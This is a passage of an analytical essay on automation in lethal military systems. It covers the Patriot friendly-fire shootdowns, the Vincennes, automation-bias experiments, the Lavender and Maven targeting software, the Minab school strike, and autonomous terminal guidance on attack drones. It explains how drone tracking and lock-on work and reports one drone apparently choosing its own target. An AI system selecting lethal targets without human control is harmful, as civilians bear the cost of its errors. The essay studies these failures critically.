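Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported in its review of Patriot's performance that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

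In his last email home, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, a Patriot killed him near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official sequence of events. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report increased confidence in the others.

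Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 100 times. If the errors are independent, both will make the mistake once in 10,000 times. If a single fault causes both errors, both will be wrong about once in 100 times, and the second report adds almost nothing. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of nonexistent ballistic missiles. The two batteries may therefore have been confirming an error they produced together.

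The Post reports that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley writes that the officer in charge there, the tactical director, told the batteries only to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on White's aircraft instead.

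Hawley's version explains more, and he led the laboratory's later work on the accidents, though he published this account 14 years afterward. If he is right, the new precaution helped to cause the second shootdown. Because the launchers were on standby and the computer was in automatic mode, ordering the launchers to get ready allowed the computer to fire. The officer who gave the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

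### How the safeguards failed together

The rules for classifying targets were too broad. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, and the British board thought they should have based them on what Iraq was known to have. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's earlier finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for such missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

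Identification also failed. The Tornado's transponder, which answers the coded signal, had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. An encrypted reply (Mode 4) would have prevented the engagement. The battery could also have requested an unencrypted reply (Mode 1), but nobody had loaded the codes. The board of inquiry counted this as a cause too, though a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled both modes. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said that joint tests had found problems telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

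Other units might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery had little contact with them. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British board thought the missing equipment might also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes. If so, one late shipment may have weakened two safeguards that seemed independent.

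The crew's training made it even harder to catch the mistake. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience, and that it measured readiness by how well they performed rote drills.

Trusting the system would have been more reasonable in the war it was designed for. Let $M$ be the number of enemy missiles, $N$ the number of friendly flights and $f$ the chance that the computer labels a flight as a missile. If it recognises every real missile, the share of its missile warnings that are false is

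$$\frac{fN}{fN + M}$$

In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mislabeled one flight in 10,000, it would give about four false warnings and nine real ones, so about 31% of its warnings would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than 0.5% would be false. The computer would be equally accurate in both wars, but a crew that had learned to trust it in the war with 900 missiles would shoot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. The Defense Science Board made the same point less formally when it called the system's largely automatic operation a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

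Ding traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write detailed requirements first, and soldiers try the product only when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. This explains the broad criteria well, as it does the automatic mode, in which Hawley complains that operators had few chances to intervene, but it doesn't explain the late shipment or the Tornado's faulty transponder.

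### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. According to the official investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them.

They had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew had. They also had better data but still made the wrong decision.

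The Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew expecting an attack unconsciously misreads the evidence to fit that expectation. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but RCA left it out. An operator who saw an altitude of 10,000 feet therefore had to remember or look up an earlier figure, say 9,400 feet, to know that the aircraft was climbing. One explanation is that somebody mistook the aircraft's range for its altitude. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so a climbing airliner would have seemed to dive.

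Aegis may have been partly responsible. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction, which Ding summarises, suggests that the system automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received correct figures for the wrong aircraft. Nothing on the display alerted them to the change. The finding that Aegis supplied accurate data may therefore be true but give the system too much credit.

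The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer, while the crew of the Vincennes misread information that was broadly correct. Telling operators to be more sceptical of their screens might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. An independent check that the crew could complete in time could have helped in both cases.

Investigators mostly looked for fault in the crews. Ding counts over 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to RCA. After White's death, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone, and White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.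 Central Command had also found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

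*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied reliance on automation in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Participants also followed wrong advice from the aid even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. They were students who risked nothing by being wrong, so the exact figures probably do not apply to a missile crew.

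Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. Participants answered, saw a recommendation attributed to a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short course on a weapon could make operators more trusting without making them better judges of it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and the experiment did not test military training.

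Hawley reports that when the Army tested later Patriot software with real crews, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. Scripted tests can miss this problem. Before the Vincennes shootdown, congressional auditors had found that crews testing Aegis could work out roughly when a simulated threat would come, from which direction, and what type it would be.

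Boredom makes the bias worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that they lose the habit of doing its job themselves, so they are slow to take over when it fails. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if a person sits at the console.

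Automation bias explains only part of what happened to the Tornado. The Patriot crew checked for a friendly reply and had almost nothing else to check. A more suspicious crew with the same screen, the same broken links and the same minute to decide might well have fired too. Calling the crew's trust a bias is also somewhat unfair, because the Army had taught them to trust the system.

### Defence at missile speed

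Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute, and an officer needs 10 seconds to check each one. She can approve only six shots, and the other 14 missiles get through. More officers would help only if they could divide the targets among themselves without confusion. Wiener's timing condition applies here to a defender, who can cause a disaster by acting too late as well as by failing to stop the machine.

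Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts this argument. He thinks defence against a large salvo clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who distrust the system and intervene too much can also cause it to fail. One such salvo came in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The defenders launched more Patriot interceptors than the United States had ever fired in a single event, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025).

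A missile defence system that fails to fire can also lead to more deaths than one that fires at the wrong target. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software had grown over many hours of operation until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Engineers knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

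After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles and wrote that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

However, people sometimes apply the argument from speed too broadly. It justifies automatic fire at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, but not at a single descending object in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Commanders can restrict automatic fire to certain kinds of track, or to times when a salvo is on its way, and can route returning pilots away from the danger area. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. People set such limits beforehand, when they have time to think, so the limits don't depend on a tired operator noticing an error within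 a minute.

The Board also wanted more operator involvement and control. Hawley's evidence suggests this will achieve little unless operators have much more training and better information. Another way to intervene would not have saved either aircraft if the crew had no reason to use it.

### What the shootdowns say about Patriot's record

Despite the two accidents, Patriots performed well against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements against ballistic missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths, and the Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims all nine as successes.

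Nine engagements are too few to establish how reliable the system was. A system that destroyed three missiles in four would still hit nine in a row about one time in 13. The targets may also have been easy. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that they were slower than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board replied in part that the missiles' short range, and the need to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons, made them somewhat demanding targets.

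The accident rate depends on the denominator. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18%. Ding gives three out of 12, or 25%, apparently by including the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 coalition flights. The 18% figure measures how often a launch was a mistake, while the rate per flight measures the risk to a pilot on an average sortie. Neither can be applied to a war with more missiles or fewer friendly aircraft.

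Friendly fire has continued with other weapons and crews. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six aircrew survived, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reports. Many observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

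## Target lists made by software and approved by people

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Officers who plan attacks on buildings or particular people often have days, which should give them far better control over the result. But many now work from target lists that software helped compile. This is decision-support software because a person must still approve every strike, but that person may have little basis for judging the targets.

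### From data to strike

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. It starts by collecting data on the residents, such as phone records, messages, camera footage and the names of known members. Mistakes can enter even at this stage, for example when a man lends his phone to his brother. Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether the phone-mast data used by an Israeli tool for monitoring evacuations in Gaza were accurate enough to inform military decisions.

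Software then scores each resident on how closely his data resemble those of known members. A man who changes phones often and shares a chat group with two fighters might score 0.82 out of 1. He would get the same score whether he was a fighter himself or a phone repairman who lived next door to them.

Next, an officer sets a threshold. The man goes on the list if it is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9. By choosing this number, the officer may affect more lives than anyone later in the process, without seeing any names.

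An analyst reviews the names on the list. For each target she approves, planners choose a weapon and a time and estimate how many civilians the strike will kill. A commander then decides whether to go ahead. These later steps rarely correct an earlier mistake. For example, using a smaller bomb may spare the neighbours, but not a man who was listed by mistake.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system of this kind in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the system. They said the army had designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to them, the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in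 Gaza, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

According to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers did this knowing that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

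The Conversation describes two related systems from the same reporting. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposed buildings to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" alerted the military when a man marked as a target came home, often to his family, so marking the wrong man could lead to several deaths.

One officer defended Lavender as more reliable than a soldier on the ground. In remarks relayed by Ynetnews, he said that everyone had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine worked objectively, "making it easier on us". He has a point, since grief may impair an officer's judgment but does not affect software. But Wiener worried about people finding a terrible decision easier because a machine has made part of it.

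The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the main claims. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people the military may attack. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must decide on the strike after assessing the civilian harm expected from that particular strike.

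Abraham's sources said that people approved the targets while barely checking them, not that nobody approved them, so much of this denial does not address the accusation. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what officers did, and both accounts could be accurate. But they conflict on one point. The IDF says that analysts may not rely solely on a person's presence in the database, whereas the sources say that the army gave officers general permission to adopt the lists. The IDF's statement does not settle the matter because it gives no error rate, review time or number of names.

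### What others have confirmed

The Guardian published a similar account at the same time, but it relied on the same six officers, so it adds little independent support.

The military's own statements provide some better support. In November 2023, before the Lavender story, the military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The military also confirms that Habsora suggests objects for analysts to investigate and that it first used the system in operations in 2021.

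A later investigation carried by the NZ Herald reports that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. That is hard to reconcile with the description of Lavender as just a database. A former military leader said a different tool had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Several officers had long worried that the speed hid flaws, and reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether the intelligence had come from human analysts. Without that information, a commander would struggle to know which questions to ask about a target.

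The three famous figures are still much less certain. They come from a small group of anonymous officers, and the 20-second figure comes from just one of them. It is also unclear what the 37,000 were. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports claims that Unit 8200, Israel's cyber-intelligence organisation, widened Lavender's search settings early in the war. If the new settings picked out men of fighting age with a connection to anyone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, being on the list would be little evidence that a man was a lawful target. Officers might have treated such a list as leads to investigate or as people to kill, and the software's output would look the same either way.

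### What the figures would mean

If the figures held for the whole list, the number of wrong names would be

$$37{,}000 \times 0.10 = 3{,}700$$

and the total time spent on review would be

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight hours a day could approve the entire list in 26 days. If 100 analysts worked ten hours a day, they could spend a full hour on each name and finish in 37 days. The army may not have been able to spare 100 analysts, but the reviewers were not responding to an incoming missile, so a 20-second review would have been a choice about staff and pace.

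The 20-second check would not have caught many mistakes either. Checking that a target is a man removes a wrong name only if it belongs to a woman. If 100 of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, a perfect check would still leave 3,600 wrong names on the list.

In the calculation above, "errors in 10% of cases" means that one name in ten on the list was wrong. The phrase could also mean that Lavender misjudged 10% of everyone it scored. In that case a much larger share of the names would be wrong, because there are many more civilians than fighters.

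To see why, take an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the fighters, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of the civilians. It flags

$$0.90 \times 30{,}000 = 27{,}000 \text{ fighters}, \qquad 0.01 \times 970{,}000 = 9{,}700 \text{ civilians}$$

The list has 36,700 names, and 26% of them are wrong, yet the developers could truthfully say that their software classifies almost 99% of the population correctly. Patriot crews in Iraq also faced this problem, called the base-rate effect. If the software's specificity were only 90%, it would flag 97,000 civilians, and nearly four in five names on the list would be wrong.

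Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 21,000 | 970 | 4% |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% | 97% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

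Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. A commander who has run out of targets and asks for more names may not realise that most of the added names would be those of civilians.

Careful review can correct many of these errors. Suppose analysts reject 80% of the civilians on the medium list and, by mistake, 5% of the fighters. That leaves 1,940 civilians among 27,590 names, or 7%. To review the list well, analysts need information the software did not use. If they see only the score and the data behind it, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the software.

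An army may also never learn its real error rate. After a strike destroys a house, little evidence may remain of whether the man inside was a fighter. If the army then counts every dead man on the list as a fighter, its records will show no errors.

### Maven in the Iran war

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian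 Law* (2026) cites reports that the Pentagon has also connected Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

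The pace of the strikes doesn't show how quickly people reviewed the targets. Many of the targets were fixed sites, which the military has been listing for decades. But the last stage of preparation did speed up. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

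### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts are higher, and The Intercept (2026) reports at least 175 dead.

President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible, but by 11 March a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike. One official told The Intercept that the strike was a "targeting error" based on long outdated coordinates, and that the military had mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security traces the error to how the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the site.

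The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complains that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target.

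The United States had seven years to act on what the analyst saw, so the failure was not one of speed in the usual sense. As at OpenAI, the people making the decision did not learn what another part of the organisation had noticed, which in Wiener's comparison is ataxia rather than paralysis.

Another warning apparently came much closer to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted users to recheck old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. According to the Egypt Independent, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

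Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials do not know whether one would have saved the school.

### Did AI play a part?

In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed human analysts for failing to spot the new walls or to enter public information about the school in the database. Software could have compared old and new satellite images, and a simple internet search might have revealed the mistake. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike.

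The accounts agree that the error began with people, who had classified the site as military. No published evidence shows that any software mistook the school for a base. The accounts disagree about what happened later. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven received the site with its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

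Both the officials and Palantir could be right. Software can work as its maker promised and still contribute to a disaster if its users think it does more. A planner who believes that Maven checks the age of its intelligence will take the absence of a warning as a good sign, when it means nothing. Participants in the automation-bias experiments missed events for much the same reason.

If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders made the opposite mistake and overrode a correct warning from a computer. The military may have trusted software too much in one place and too little in another, so general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not have prevented both mistakes.

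The evidence therefore supports a limited role for AI, which affected how fast the planning went and what staff thought someone else had checked. It does not show that a list drawn up by hand would have left out the school. The evidence for even this limited role comes from anonymous accounts of a report that the Pentagon has not released. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon had still not stated the causes in late November, according to an article in The Atlantic cited in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

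The law is the same whether the error began with a person or a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though its report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

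### Whether such software can reduce civilian harm

The Minab strike also gives armed forces a reason to want more software. No analyst can reread decades of files on thousands of sites just before a war, but a program might compare every site with recent satellite images, business listings and public maps, and send the doubtful ones to a person. Several targeting experts have expressed hope for such checks, according to NDTV. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for anything that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

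The IDF claims that its tools show analysts the latest relevant sources and so reduce errors and harm to civilians. Israeli officers also argue that fast systems protect their own troops, as in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*. Both benefits are plausible, but the same software could protect soldiers without protecting civilians, or the reverse.

An army could test the claim about civilians fairly cheaply. It could take files on schools, clinics and homes that it knows to be civilian, give them outdated military labels, and mix them into practice target lists. Some teams would review the lists with the software and some without it, under the time pressure of a real campaign. The army would count how many false targets each team caught and how many real targets it wrongly rejected. Running the test at several speeds would also show how fast review can go before it stops working.

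Investigators should also check real targets, because real data have faults that nobody thought to include in the practice lists. They should draw a random sample and examine each target from scratch, without seeing the software's score. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. An error rate of 1% would still mean about ten wrong targets on a day with 1,000.

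The army's own logs could also show how long each reviewer spent on a target, which documents they opened, how often they rejected a suggestion and who overrode a warning. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the software was very accurate or that nobody was really checking, and the random sample would show which.

Finally, the army would have to report how many targets it struck. Suppose 4% of its targets are wrong when staff compile the lists by hand and 2% are wrong when they use software. If the software also lets the army strike 500 targets a week instead of 100, wrong strikes rise from four a week to ten.

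## Drones that complete an attack without a link to the operator

An officer who works from a target list can usually cancel a strike until somebody launches the weapon. The pilot of a small attack drone sees the target minutes or seconds before impact, but jamming often cuts the radio link before the drone arrives. Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with software that finishes the attack without the link. In most cases, the drone hits a target that a pilot picked on a screen. At least one Russian drone in 2026 seems to have done some of the target selection itself.

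### Why jamming leads to onboard guidance

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. Jammers drown out the pilot's radio signals with powerful noise on the same frequencies. Small jammers protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, based on dozens of interviews. The link therefore tends to fail as the drone nears its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 to 75 metres.

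One solution is to have the drone trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Russia was the first to do this on a large scale. The other is to put a small computer on the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells one starting at $150 and says it raises the cost of a drone by 10% to 20%, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Bondar describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common systems. The pilot manually flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot sees and marks a target, the software flies the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds.

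The software follows the target by searching each new video frame for the object the pilot marked. If the object has moved right in the frame, the drone turns right until the object is back in position. Simple trackers look for the same patch of pixels, so they may lose a truck when it drives into shadow. The founder of The Fourth Law said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his software can instead recognise the target as it passes through shadows or treelines.

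A simple tracker can follow an object without identifying it. It would pursue either a school bus or a tank if the pilot marked it, so the pilot still chooses the target. This makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition.

A drone that chooses its own target searches an area for anything that fits its target profile. It can have the same airframe, camera and computer as a drone whose operator chose the target, so a witness on the ground could not tell the two apart.

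### Sixteen seconds without a link

Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 400 metres from a parked truck that the pilot has marked. It will hit the truck after

$$\frac{400}{25} = 16 \text{ seconds}$$

and nobody can cancel the attack during that time. The pilot has also lost the video, so he would not know whether to cancel it. In Wiener's comparison, he has paralysis and ataxia at once. A child walking at 1.5 metres a second could cover 24 metres in those 16 seconds, enough to get from a doorway to the truck.

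The gap is longer if the truck is moving away. If the truck is travelling at 10 metres a second, the drone closes on it at 15 metres a second, takes almost 27 seconds to reach it, and hits it about 267 metres further down the road. The pilot may have marked the truck on an empty stretch and not know that it has since reached a market.

Without a link, the operator cannot recall the drone. Nobody can recall a shell either, but a shell does not follow a moving target. If the drone's tracker switches from a truck to a car beside it, the drone flies at the car instead. However, a jammed drone without onboard guidance may crash almost anywhere, and its pilot knows even less about what it will hit.

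Better technology lengthens the gap. ZIR, another Ukrainian system that Bondar describes, locks on from a kilometre away and can operate by itself for up to three kilometres. At 25 metres a second, those distances take 40 seconds and two minutes to fly.

A pilot who locks on early also has to choose the target from a less detailed image. Suppose the camera spreads a 100-degree view over 720 pixels, and a truck six metres long stands side-on. At 400 metres, the truck is about six pixels wide. At 200 metres it is about 12, but by then the drone may be inside the jamming and the pilot may see nothing. Enlarging the image doesn't add detail. The pilot has to either mark a target he can't identify well or fly closer and risk losing the drone.

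### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 many people came to believe that an autonomous drone had hunted down humans. The claim goes back to United Nations (2021), a report by the panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. It concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target.

The passage describes an offensive that Libya's Government of National Accord announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and similar drones. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

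Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence doesn't establish which of the weapons made any given attack. The panel also placed Turkish Bayraktar drones, which people fly remotely, in the same offensive. The next sentence describes how the drones were programmed but doesn't report that one attacked without its operator. A drone that only finishes an attack on a marked target doesn't need a data link either, although the word "find" suggests that the panel meant more than this.

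Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the passage also does not mention any deaths from the Kargu-2. Some of the confusion comes from the next paragraph of the UN text, which uses the words "significant casualties" for equipment losses, specifically of the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system that Haftar's side used. A commentary in The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, applied those words to Haftar's troops.

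The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies, its own analysis and social media commentary. Readers cannot reconstruct any single strike from this list. The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The company had an obvious interest in denying it, but outsiders cannot disprove its claim from the panel's text. The report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 selected and killed someone in Libya, though one may have.

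### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The evidence from Ukraine is much fuller, though most of the figures come from people who make, buy or use the drones.

| Claim | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Hits rise from 10–20% to 70–80% | Bondar's interviews, mostly with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers (CSIS) |
| Hits rise from 20% to 80% | The Fourth Law's founder, from one brigade's preliminary results (Kyiv Independent) |
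| Hit rate rises two to five times | The Fourth Law (Hindustan Times) |
| Successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, by September | Ukraine's defence ministry (Hindustan Times) |

If a drone hits with probability $p$, an army needs on average $1/p$ drones for each hit. At a hit rate of 10–20%, it needs five to ten drones, and at 70–80%, about 1.3 or 1.4. Bondar similarly reports that units often need one or two guided drones for a target instead of eight or nine. The saving would easily pay for a $150 module.

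The percentages are comparable only if they count the same thing. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 50 before the pilot sees a target. The other 50 lock on, and 40 of them hit. The hit rate is 80% among drones that locked on and 40% among all those launched. The comparison also depends on the pilots' skill, since Bondar was told that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50% without guidance. The ministry's tenfold increase is in the number of strikes, which would rise if the army bought more guided drones, even if the hit rate stayed the same.

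A pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did not handle moving vehicles well on uneven ground. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI. Guidance probably helps a great deal where jamming is heavy, but nobody has published a trial that shows how much.

The software has improved since she wrote her study. In September 2026, Ukraine's ministry required drones in a test to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said a person still decides when to use the technology.

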